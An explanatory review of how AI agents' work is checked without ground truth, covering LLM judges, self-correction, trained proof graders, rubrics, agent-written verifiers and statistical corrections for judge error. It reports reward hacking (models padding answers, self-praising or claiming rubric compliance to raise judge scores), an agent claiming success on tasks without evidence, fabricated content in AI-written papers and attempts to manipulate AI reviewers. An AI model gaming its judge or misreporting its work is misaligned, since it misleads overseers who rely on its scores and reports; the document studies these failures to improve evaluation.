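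Some of the disagreement came from mistakes. Baig and colleagues attributed 17% of the disagreements in the recorded discussions to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to one not knowing about earlier work. More time would probably help with both. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

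In 23% of cases, the researchers instead had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalize. An experiment might eventually show who was right in those cases, but it can't settle a further 21%, where they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently.

The meaning of a judge's score against experts' labels depends on whether one proposal in each pair really is better. Suppose one is, and that researchers make independent mistakes. If two researchers agree 77% of the time, each is right about 87% of the time (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77). A perfect judge would then score only about 87% against a single researcher's labels, because it would lose points whenever that researcher was wrong. If neither proposal is really better, the score measures only how well the judge predicts one person's preferences.

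Essay marking has the same difficulty, even though examiners have marking guides and long practice. On one set of essays in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the human marks used for comparison matched the official mark exactly 51.4% of the time. The best LLM judge matched it 29.8% of the time, which is 21.6 percentage points below the human rate, a fairer baseline than perfect agreement.

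*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that three human examiners marked 1, 7 and 8, and three LLM judges marked 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The models look accurate when measured against the examiners' average of 5.3, but no examiner gave the answer a 5 or a 6. The examiner who gave it 1 objected that it reached an acceptable conclusion without the decisive section of the law. All three models noticed the same omission but treated it as a minor fault. The examiners and the models mostly agreed about what the answer contained, but disagreed about how many marks to deduct for the omission.

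## Can a model check its own work?

Suppose an agent answers $48 to the earlier question about a coat that costs $40 after a 20% discount. A language model can be used to catch the mistake in four ways. The agent can reread its answer and look for errors. It can answer the question several times and take the most common answer. A second copy of the model can critique the answer. Or a developer can train a separate verifier on answers that people have graded.

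How well any of these works depends on whether the checks miss the same errors. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of wrong answers, and an answer passes only if both accept it. If their misses are independent, a wrong answer passes both 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If they miss exactly the same answers, it passes both 10% of the time, and the second checker adds nothing. When the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that passes both is

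0.01 + 0.09ρ,

which is 5.5% for ρ = 0.5. A model that rereads its own answer is likely to be near the bad end of this range. If it thinks the discount is 20% of the sale price, $48 will look right the second time too.

### Rereading an answer

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again, with no outside information. On 200 grade-school math problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, one review cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. Earlier researchers had reported gains, but their programs stopped the reviews once the answer matched the known correct one, which is impossible when the correct answer isn't already known. When the reviews stopped this way, GPT-4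 reached 97.5% on the math problems.

Reviewing is especially risky for a model that is usually right. If a share p of its first answers is right, and it spoils a fraction b of those and fixes a fraction c of the wrong ones, its accuracy changes by

(1 − p)c − pb.

When 95.5% of a model's initial answers are correct (p = 0.955), having the model review them lowers accuracy unless it fixes wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

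Newer models do better, particularly when an answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on satisfiability problems, which involve finding true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. Finding these values can be hard, but a model can check a proposed set one condition at a time. All five models improved. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and its revisions made none of its right answers wrong. On difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, it corrected 20% of its wrong answers but changed 38% of its right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%.

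Some of the other gains were substantial, such as DeepSeek V3.1's rise from 13.5% to 20.0% on expert-level questions. But Stav and colleagues didn't test whether the models would have gained as much by using the extra calls for a vote. Apparent self-correction can also come from a poor first prompt. On one writing task, Huang and colleagues found that having the model review its answer raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they moved the instructions from the review prompt into the original question, the first attempt scored 81.8, and the review lowered the score to 75.1.

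### Reports of success without evidence

Agents also have to judge whether they have finished a task. Ding and colleagues mention an early failure in the chemistry agent ChemCrow, where GPT-4 could not reliably tell its correct results from its flawed ones. In *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, Chen (2025) gave an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight small machine-learning tasks and prompted it to reflect on and criticize its own work. The agent reported success on all eight, but none had the evidence Chen required, which was a record of a completed run and the expected output files.

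Chen then required this evidence and added checks before and after each run. Seven tasks passed, and the checks blocked the eighth because its plan contained placeholder values. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Chen ran each system once, and the original agent didn't have to record its runs, so it may have done some of the work without leaving the required evidence. The checks also mostly confirm that files exist, and test the numbers in them only if the task's plan includes such a test. Still, checking that a file exists takes little effort, and the result doesn't depend on how confident the agent sounds.

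### Does it matter who wrote the answer?

A model may overlook a mistake in its own text that it would notice in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested this by presenting the same errors as the model's own text and as someone else's. It calls the drop in corrections for the model's own text a blind spot, and measured a 41.4% blind spot for Claude Sonnet 4. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an average blind spot of 64.5% for 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error could prompt a model to correct it, so the model often had the knowledge it needed.

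*Cross-Context Review* proposes having the model review the finished text in a new session, as if someone else had written it. This should help the model notice its own mistakes, although the paper didn't measure that directly. It won't help if the model misunderstands something, such as how discounts work, because it will have the same misunderstanding in the new session.

Self-preference is a related problem. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that LLM judges can recognize their own text and tend to favor it. Researchers now often account for this bias. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) left Claude Opus 4.6 out of their comparison of graders because they had used it to write flawed proofs.

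LLM judges may also prefer text by language models in general. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), LLM reviewers preferred the LLM-written research paper in 66% of pairings and the human-written one in 26%. This doesn't establish bias, since the preferred papers could have been better. A clearer test is to compare how often a judge accepts its own wrong answers with how often it accepts another model's wrong answers to the same questions. If it accepts its own more often, quality can't be the reason.

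Using a checker from another company avoids strict self-preference, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. In the test on competition mathematics described earlier, at least six of eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited about seven times as many rubric items as a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Yet the two made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, such as often accepting an answer that met only part of a requirement. This doesn't show that they erred on the same answers, and both models come from OpenAI, so the comparison doesn't test a checker from another company.

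### Voting and debate

Voting over repeated answers works when the right answer is the model's most common one. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly on each independent attempt. The majority of nine attempts is then right 73% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the majority is right only 27% of the time. Voting therefore corrects occasional mistakes, but it makes the final answer wrong more often when the model is usually wrong.

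On grade-school math, slips seem to have been the larger problem for GPT-3.5. Huang and colleagues found that its accuracy rose from 76.7% with one answer to 82.5% with a vote among three and 88.2% with a vote among nine. Two rounds of debate, in which three copies of the model read one another's answers and revised their own, also took nine responses but reached only 83.0%. Debate probably did worse than voting because the copies' errors were no longer independent once they had read one another's answers. These results come from one old model on one set of problems, so they aren't strong evidence about debate among current models.

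Debate should be most useful when one participant can point to something that the others can check. In the Fermat project, for example, an agent found its own algebra mistake after another agent objected to a lemma it had approved. A participant with different information, such as one who has read the original data, can help in the same way. But if every copy of the model mistakenly takes 20% of the sale price, they will all agree on $48 and have nothing to debate. Their agreement shows only that the model gives this answer consistently, and the error can be found only by checking the calculation.

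### Training a model to grade proofs

The best case for using models to check work comes from graders trained on experts' marks. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the Chinese company DeepSeek built for proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians then marked a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.

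The grader reads a proof without a reference solution, lists any faults and gives a mark. In training, its reward was 1 minus the distance between its mark and the mathematician's, so it earned 0.5 for giving a 1 to a proof that deserved 0.5. The grader could therefore earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right mark, even if it invented the faults. To prevent this, mathematicians also scored a sample of the grader's criticisms, and Shao and colleagues used these scores to train another model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults were real. Including the meta-verifier's score in the reward raised the average quality of the criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96, though the meta-verifier itself measured this improvement.

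The grader then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. At first this model tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the grader easily found flaws in them. Shao and colleagues therefore had it assess each proof it wrote, and based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the assessment. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns up to 0.24 if the model describes its faults accurately, and nothing if the model rates it as perfect.

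In the last two rounds of training, no mathematician marked the new proofs. The grader read each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every fault the grader reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the most serious criticisms, the proof got the corresponding low mark. If no reading found a real fault, the proof got a 1. Shao and colleagues report that these automatic marks agreed well with experts' judgments.

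Repeated reading works well for faults that the grader sometimes detects. If it detects a fault 10% of the time, 64 independent readings would all miss it only about once in 850 proofs. But if the grader can't detect a fault at all, every reading misses it and the proof gets a 1, which trains the next version of the grader to accept the same fault.

The system wrote proofs, revised them in response to the grader's criticisms and stopped early if one passed 64 readings. Mathematicians checked its highest-scoring proofs and confirmed that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These results are good evidence that a trained grader can lead a model to correct proofs. We can't determine f from them, because the mathematicians checked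 only the highest-scoring proof for each problem.

A later project, *QED-Nano* (2026), trained a very small model to write proofs, with an existing LLM as the grader. Its developers compared possible graders on 438 solutions that people had graded and a sample of problems from their own training set. They ignored constant differences between graders, such as one grader giving every proof an extra point, because training rewards a proof for scoring above other proofs of the same problem. They chose GPT-OSS-20B, which did about as well as the alternatives on the training problems and cost much less. Giving it a reference solution made its grading slightly worse.

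### How do proof graders compare with people?

Ospanov and colleagues tested models as graders on 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 US olympiad. They had inserted errors into correct proofs, and experts marked the results from 0 to 7. They measured agreement between graders with a version of kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. No general-purpose model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and without them the best score was 0.53.

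Fine-tuning on artificial examples raised the score of one open model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 0.36 to 0.47 with the reference material and from −0.11 to 0.06 without it, which is still close to chance. These results are discouraging for open problems, where nobody has a reference solution. The test covers only six problems, though, and deciding whether a proof deserves a 4 or a 5 is harder than deciding whether it is correct.

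On that simpler decision, *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap open models agreed with the correct verdicts about as well as leading models did, at 1% to 10% of the cost. It also found that requiring a unanimous verdict made accepted proofs more reliable, while a majority vote accepted more of the correct proofs. Suppose three graders each have t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, and their errors are independent. A majority vote gives t = 0.97 and f = 0.028. Requiring unanimity lowers f to 0.001 but also lowers t to 0.73. If the graders share errors, f falls less in both cases.

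### What happens when a model is trained to please the judge?

An LLM judge's score depends on both the answer's quality and the judge's quirks. A model trained to raise the score can improve its answers or exploit the quirks, and exploiting the quirks may be easier. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known quirks in a judge to observe this. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on an ordinary LLM judge's score plus a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as praising its own answer.

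In six of eight experiments, the model learned to collect the bonus, and its total reward kept rising while the ordinary score leveled off or fell. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, training without a bonus raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The model began exploiting a bonus sooner if the feature it rewarded already tended to appear in good answers. On a set of instruction-following tasks, it began exploiting a bonus for certain words at about step 116 and a bonus for self-praise at about step 478.

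Real judges have similar weaknesses. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes models that earned credit by claiming that their answers met the rubric. With a new prompt that required the judge to ignore such claims and quote supporting text, the mean score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Part of that drop could have occurred because the new prompt was too strict.

A stronger judge is harder to fool. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions and examined the rubric items for which the judge newly gave it credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of this credit that three leading models all rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

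But even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. After training with the stronger judge, the three leading models chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they chose the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, so adding material usually raised the score. The comparison relies on LLM judges and would be stronger if doctors had made it too.

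In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing a task where a program can calculate the true score. Models had to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request, based on ten features such as the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can work out exactly which features determined each decision. One of the rewards gave full credit if the named features were enough to determine the decision, with no penalty for extra ones. If three features matter and the model names eight, including those three, it gets full credit from this reward, but its true score, which also counts precision, is 0.55.

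Models trained on this reward learned to pad their explanations. They ended with a reward of 0.94, but their true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.87. Using an LLM judge as the reward in the same study did no harm, because the judge ranked explanations in much the same order as the true score. The models were small, and the damage from padding varied between repeated experiments. Still, the result shows that an imperfect judge can be safe to train against if it doesn't reward a shortcut the model can find.

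It is harder to tell whether this affects the models people use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. That is one commentator's impression, and it doesn't show how OpenAI trained the model.

### AI writers and AI reviewers

Developers can check whether a model is exploiting its training judge by also scoring its answers with a judge that plays no part in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger model from a different family. If the training judge's scores rise while the other judge's fall, the model is probably exploiting the training judge, since a constant bias in either judge can't make the scores move in opposite directions. If both scores rise, the answers may be better, or both judges may reward the same irrelevant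 feature.

Systems that write research papers face this ambiguity. In *AppliedScientist* (2026), one model revises a paper in response to reviews from another. When the original papers were written by people, the reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 for the originals to 6.53 for the best revision of each. Some of that gain comes from choosing the highest of several scores, as explained earlier. The developers also had a separate AI reviewer score the papers, without showing its reviews to the writer. Its scores rose too, and the developers concluded that the papers had really improved.

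The second reviewer is good evidence that the writer wasn't just exploiting one model's quirks. It is weaker evidence of quality, because each revision replaces more human writing with a model's, and *LLM-REVal* suggests that LLM reviewers may favor model-written text regardless of its quality. Researchers could help settle the question by comparing the originals and revisions without knowing which is which.

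AI reviewers agree only moderately with one another. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers by AI systems, used three of them. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.48 between their scores. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 came closest to the human experts, differing from them by about one point on average. But the experts saw only the 79 papers that had done well with the AI reviewers, so the comparison can't show how many good papers those reviewers had turned down. The organizers also found two papers containing attempts to manipulate the AI reviewers.

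High review scores don't rule out invented material. Papers by Jr. AI Scientist, a system that extends an existing research paper, received an average rating of 5.75, the highest of the six systems in one comparison. The developers' own paper, *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), still concludes that review scores are not enough, and that authors need to inspect such papers themselves and report any fabrications they find.

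## Can a checkable criterion be written for a task without ground truth?

Suppose a bank has an agent write a memo recommending whether to lend a couple $360,000 to buy a house appraised at $400,000. There is no correct answer to compare the recommendation with and, as with a forecast or a medical treatment, the eventual outcome won't settle whether it was right. The bank can still check much of the memo by splitting it into separate claims:

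| What does the checking | Examples from the memo |
|---|---|
| A program | The loan is 90% of the appraised value. Every required field has an entry. Debt payments are below the bank's limit of 40% of income. |
| A source | The payslips show an income of $8,000 a month. The appraisal report gives a value of $400,000. |
| Judgment | The couple's income is likely to last. The risk is acceptable at this interest rate. |

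*MortarBench* (2026), a test of agents on mortgage applications, describes this work as largely checking an applicant's claims against documents and guidelines. Even a short document can contain many claims to check. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) extracted an average of 63 claims from each 900- to 1,200-word memo written by OpenAI's Codex agent.

The three groups overlap. A program can confirm that a $360,000 loan is 90% of $400,000, and someone can check the $400,000 against the appraisal report, but the appraiser's valuation is itself a judgment. If the house would sell for only $360,000, the bank is lending the house's full value.

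Lending rules also combine numbers with judgment. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) requires US national banks to set "clear and measurable" underwriting standards, including loan-to-value limits. Under guidance from the Federal Reserve and other agencies, a home loan for 90% or more of the appraised value counts as high loan-to-value unless it has "appropriate credit support", such as mortgage insurance. A program can check the 90% threshold and search for the word "insurance", but someone has to decide whether the support is appropriate.

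### Rubrics written by experts

One way to check the judgment in an answer is to have experts list what a good answer should contain. OpenAI's HealthBench does this for 5,000 medical conversations. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians helped build it and that its rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria. Each describes something to include or avoid and is worth a number of points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied these rubrics to 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries. A typical summary had 12 criteria, and about 70% of the criteria described something to include.

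The points add up to one score, so a response can make up for missing a vital item by meeting several minor ones. A loan memo could score 95% even if it overlooked a borrower's bankruptcy last year. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, gives no credit to a response that meets too few of its 30 criteria, but no single criterion is essential. A bank would need to mark a few items as mandatory and reject any memo that missed one.

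The newer HealthBench Professional has 525 cases based on clinicians' questions, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians, while doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the doctors gave worse answers or left out points in the rubric that they considered obvious.

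PaperBench uses rubrics to grade agents that try to reproduce machine-learning papers. Experts divide each paper into a hierarchy of requirements, and *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) mentions one with 1,273 items at the lowest level. UniPat AI's *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) takes a similar approach to 93 experiments in fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. An expert reproduces the experiment, then writes a rubric stating what evidence each item requires and how close a number has to be. The expert tries the rubric on successful, partly successful and invalid attempts, and two other experts review it. This takes about ten hours per task.

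The benchmark reruns an agent's code from scratch and scores only the results of the rerun. Programs check items such as units and numerical tolerances, and GPT-5.6 Sol judges those that need knowledge of the field. A score above 90% counts as a full reproduction, so an agent can achieve one while failing items worth nearly a tenth of the score. The best agent achieved a full reproduction on 13 of the 93 tasks.

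These experts can write precise rubrics because they have already done the task and know the published result. A credit officer who worked through every application to write its rubric would have already decided whether to make the loan. The bank could instead use one rubric for all applications, but it would omit facts that matter only for this couple, such as the fact that both work for the same struggling company.

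### What can a full score miss?

Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, give an example of a gap in a rubric. A user asks for a column of totals in a sales spreadsheet. The rubric checks that the column exists, that the totals are right and that the other sheets haven't changed. One agent enters formulas, and another pastes in the same totals as fixed numbers. Both get full marks, but only the formulas will update when someone corrects a sales figure. The gap is easy to miss without comparing the two spreadsheets.

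RubricCraft has models look for problems like this in attempted solutions and then revise the rubric. On 259 spreadsheet tasks, rubrics that a model wrote from the request and the original spreadsheet passed 42.6% of wrong outputs. RubricCraft's rubrics passed 29.5% and rejected none of the outputs that the benchmark's own program accepted. But RubricCraft had an advantage in this comparison, because its rubric writer could see how a reference solution differed from the original spreadsheet. A rubric writer wouldn't have that help with the loan decision, which has no reference solution.

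Comparing attempts also can't reveal a requirement that every attempt misses. When Hasanbeig and colleagues revised rubrics using attempts by three models, some of the changes made the rubrics worse, for instance by accepting a mistake that all three models had made. To find gaps in a rubric, *Rubricon* (2026) has a model write a response designed to satisfy the whole rubric, and a reviewer then lists what is still missing. A bank could do this with an experienced loan officer as the reviewer.

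Even a complete rubric may not test whether the recommendation is right. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) generates rubrics for financial research, and one item requires a credit analysis to commit to a supported conclusion and explain what it implies. A memo in favor of the couple's loan and a memo against it could both meet that item and every other item on the list. Full scores would show that both memos were thorough, but the bank would still have to choose between them.

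### Verifiers written by agents

An agent can also write the checking program. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 222 tasks, including customer service for a bank and software fixes. For each task, the agent got the same instructions and software environment as someone solving it, but no correct solution. It had to write a program that accepts or rejects any proposed solution. The researchers then ran the programs on 4,993 solutions that the agent had not seen, including different correct solutions to the same task and deliberate attempts to fool the check.

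Across 19 models running in the same agent software, the programs accepted 21% to 70% of right solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of wrong ones. VerifierBench combines the two percentages in a balanced score:

right solutions accepted + wrong solutions rejected − 100.

This is t − f in percentage points. A perfect program scores 100, and one that accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0. GPT-6 Astra scored highest in this comparison, at 62.1, by accepting 67.4% of correct solutions and rejecting 94.6% of wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.0 in the shared software but 66.2 in Anthropic's own Claude Code, the highest score among all 36 combinations of model and software.

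These programs are more useful for accepting solutions than for rejecting them. If half of all solutions are right, GPT-6 Astra's rates mean that 93% of accepted solutions are right, but only 74% of rejected ones are wrong. The researchers constructed many of the wrong solutions, though, and an agent's natural mistakes may be easier or harder to catch.

Most of the false rejections behind the 67.4% acceptance rate come from programs that reject every solution. The other programs rarely reject a correct one. In separate runs with GPT-6 Astra, between 68 and 75 of the 222 programs rejected every solution, and they accounted for at least 93% of the false rejections. For nine models with earlier records, the share was 88% to 96%.

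A single mistaken requirement can make a checking program reject every correct solution. In one task, an agent had to submit a customer's application for a bank card and record why the customer was closing an account. The instructions allowed it to look up the customer's past disputes, which changes nothing in the bank's records. The program's list of permitted actions omitted this lookup, so it rejected all nine correct solutions. In another task, the program had to recognize three office items in an order, but its list of keywords didn't include headphones, so it counted only two items and rejected all nine correct solutions. A program for checking loan memos could fail the same way if it required a field called "annual income" and the bank's template used "yearly income".

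The agents could test their programs before submitting them, but their tests often missed these mistakes. In eight of the 16 faulty programs that Yin and colleagues examined, the agent had tried only solutions that already fit the mistaken requirement. For example, if a program wrongly forbids changes to one folder, a test solution that changes a different folder won't reveal the mistake. In the other eight, the agent never got a correct solution to pass but submitted the program anyway. In the bank-card task, the agent had used up its 20 allowed runs and reported that the test was incomplete. The researchers chose the 16 programs to explain failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each cause is.

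Running a checking program on a correct solution from someone other than the agent would show whether the program rejects everything. A bank could run a new checking program on a few old memos that its officers consider sound, and look into any rejection. It should test programs written by people too. Yin and colleagues discarded 45 of their original 267 tasks because of faults in the source benchmarks' checks or answer keys. In 35 of those 45 tasks, the check counted skipped tests as passes.

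### Small programs learned from labeled outputs

If the bank has old memos that experts marked as good or bad, it can search for a program that reproduces those marks. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) automates this search. An LLM reads a task description and some labeled outputs and writes several sets of short Python checks. The system compares each set's verdicts with the labels. Another LLM call diagnoses why a promising set accepted some wrong outputs and rejected some right ones, and a third revises the checks. After 20 rounds, the system keeps the set with the highest F1 score. The final sets contain one to six checks, so a person can read them.

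The table shows the best set for each of four benchmarks. GPT-4.1 wrote the outputs that guided the search, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the outputs in the last column.

| Task | F1 before the search | F1 after the search | F1 on the other model's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 |
| Programming | 47.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
| Multi-step tool use | 55.6 | 96.4 | 74.3 |
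| Following instructions | 29.4 | 81.5 | 79.5 |

The scores after the search are probably too high, because Pezeshkpour and Hruschka measured them on the same labeled outputs that guided the search. They also tried 27 settings and reported the best. The last column is a fairer test, though the other model answered the same questions. Some sets scored much lower there. One for tool use fell from 85.1 to 49.7, no better than before the search.

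Some of the learned checks are superficial. One for programming looks for comments containing words such as "probably" or "maybe", and one for mathematics rejects a solution that uses the word "try" at least 12 times. These words may be good signs of a wrong answer from GPT-4.1, but another model could avoid them without getting more answers right.

The programs also depend on an LLM to extract the information they read from each output. One learned check for mathematics requires the final answer to match a "reference answer". The LLM's prompt includes the problem and the proposed solution, but no known answer. If the system got a known answer some other way, the check cannot be used for a task without ground truth. If the LLM worked out the reference answer itself, the check only tests whether the solution agrees with the LLM.

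For the loan memo, the bank would also have to choose the labels. If credit officers mark the old memos, the program learns to predict their opinions, including any mistakes they share. Repayment records don't depend on opinion, but they exist only for loans the bank made, so the search can't learn from good applications that the bank turned down. GLEAN, the diagnosis verifier, didn't have this problem because Zhang and colleagues had a recorded diagnosis for each patient.

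### Who decides what a program can check?

Someone must first sort the claims and rules, and some systems leave much of that to a language model. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each step of an agent's work against written conditions. Lean checks the formally defined conditions, Python programs check others, such as whether a web link works, and an LLM judge checks those stated only in ordinary language. An LLM also writes the conditions, so it influences which kind of check each one gets.

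Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested how well models can tell whether a fixed procedure could settle a condition or whether it needs judgment. Four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B) sorted 832 conditions from sources that included the EU AI Act and the rules of a working credit agent. On clear cases they agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.92, but on regulations kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. GPT-4o and Opus tended to call checkable conditions matters of judgment, while Sonnet and Llama more often called conditions checkable when they needed judgment.

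Of the credit agent's 73 rules, 24 needed judgment. All four models wrongly classified some of these 24 as checkable by a program. GPT-4o did so for 17, Sonnet for 15, Llama for 11 and Opus for 7. With so few rules, the 95% confidence intervals for these error rates are about 35 points wide, from 51% to 85% for GPT-4o and from 15% to 49% for Opus.

The 24 rules may also not all belong in the judgment group. The credit agent's documentation marks 20 of them as needing both a program and a judge. Rhodes counts these as judgment, which is reasonable because a program that checks half of a rule can approve an action that breaks the other half. But the models had to choose one label, and "checkable" is a less serious mistake for a mixed rule than for one that depends entirely on judgment. Of the other four rules, GPT-4o got three wrong and Opus one. Both models were also well behind the best available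 when the paper appeared. The paper is good evidence that models make this mistake, but not of how often current models make it.

Using a program to check a criterion that requires judgment is more dangerous than using an LLM judge where a program would do. A bank that sends a simple comparison to an LLM judge wastes a little money. But if it has a program decide whether a couple's credit support is appropriate, the program may pass any memo that mentions mortgage insurance, without anyone having considered whether the support is appropriate.

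A rule can be hard to check even when the software has a field for it. One of the credit agent's rules forbids recording a customer's consent unless the customer explicitly gave it. The agent fills in the consent field itself, so a program that read the field would only show what the agent had reported. The bank would need evidence that the agent can't create or change, such as a signed form.

Rhodes proposes a method called COVER, which writes a program for a rule and tests it rather than relying on the models' labels alone. The program must read fields that the agent can't write, changing the value of some field must change its verdict, and rewording the record must not. In a trial on invented records, COVER approved programs for 20 of the credit agent's 73 rules, three of them wrongly. Accepting every rule that all four models labeled checkable would have approved 41, seven of them wrongly.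 COVER's error rate was therefore about the same, but it automated about half as many rules. It also can't detect when a program covers only part of a rule. For example, one program checked only one of its rule's three requirements.

Rhodes argues that models or software must do the sorting because agents apply rules too often for people to keep up. But Rhodes also points out that whether a rule needs judgment depends on the rule, not the case. A person could therefore sort each rule once, when the bank adopts it. This is practical for 73 rules and probably for a few thousand, though it would be harder if the rules changed every week.

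### What does splitting the memo gain?

Suppose 100 memos recommend loans that the bank should refuse. In 60, a figure or a quoted fact is wrong, and in the other 40, the agent misjudged the risk. If programs and source checks catch 57 of the 60, and a credit officer catches half of the 40, 23 bad memos pass. Perfect programs and source checks would lower that only to 20. If the officer caught three quarters of the misjudgments instead, 13 would pass. Splitting the memo also helps the officer catch misjudgments, because an officer who doesn't have to recalculate ratios or look up payslips has more time to consider whether the couple's income will last.

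The bank can also replace a judgment with a rule. To enforce its limit on debt payments, a program can refuse every couple who would spend more than 40% of their income on debt. The check is exact and treats all applicants alike, but it doesn't measure whether the risk of each loan is acceptable. It refuses a couple at 41% even if they have large savings, and it can pass a couple at 39% whose employer is about to close. Choosing 40% also took judgment, but the bank made that choice once instead of for each loan. If it once lent to people above the limit, it can compare their repayments with those of people below it to find out whether 40% was a good choice.

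## How can results from an unreliable judge be corrected?

When no program can check an agent's work, people often use an LLM judge that they know makes mistakes. If they also know its error rate, they can correct its estimate of an average, such as the share of 10,000 answers that are right. They mostly can't correct its verdict on a single answer, because an error rate doesn't show which verdicts are wrong.

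### Correcting an average

Suppose a judge accepts 62% of an agent's 10,000 answers to customers. Write q for that share and p, as before, for the share of answers that are really right. The judge accepts a fraction t of the right answers and f of the wrong ones, so

q = pt + (1 − p)f = f + p(t − f).

Solving for p gives the corrected success rate:

p = (q − f) / (t − f).

If t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, then p = 0.42 / 0.7 = 0.60. The raw figure of 62% is close because the judge wrongly accepts 800 answers and wrongly rejects 600, so its mistakes nearly cancel. With the same judge, the raw figure would be 86.5% for an agent that is right 95% of the time and 34% for one that is right 20% of the time.

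Rogan and Gladen proposed this correction in 1978, and it applies to any imperfect test, including medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They simulated a judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3. For most success rates, a 95% confidence interval around the raw score almost never contained the true value, while their corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

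The values of t and f have to come from people, who label some outputs that the judge has also assessed. If they label 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the judge has assessed so many others that q is practically exact, the standard error of the corrected rate is about

√[((1 − p)² f(1 − f) + p² t(1 − t)) / 100] / (t − f).

In the example, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points. If f were 0.8 instead of 0.2, the square root would stay the same, but t − f would shrink from 0.7 to 0.1 and the standard error would grow to 24 points. If t equals f, the judge's verdicts contain no information about p.

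Some judges come close to this. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, had 14 models assess feedback on 366 faulty high-school-level Python programs. The models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so t − f was only around 0.2.

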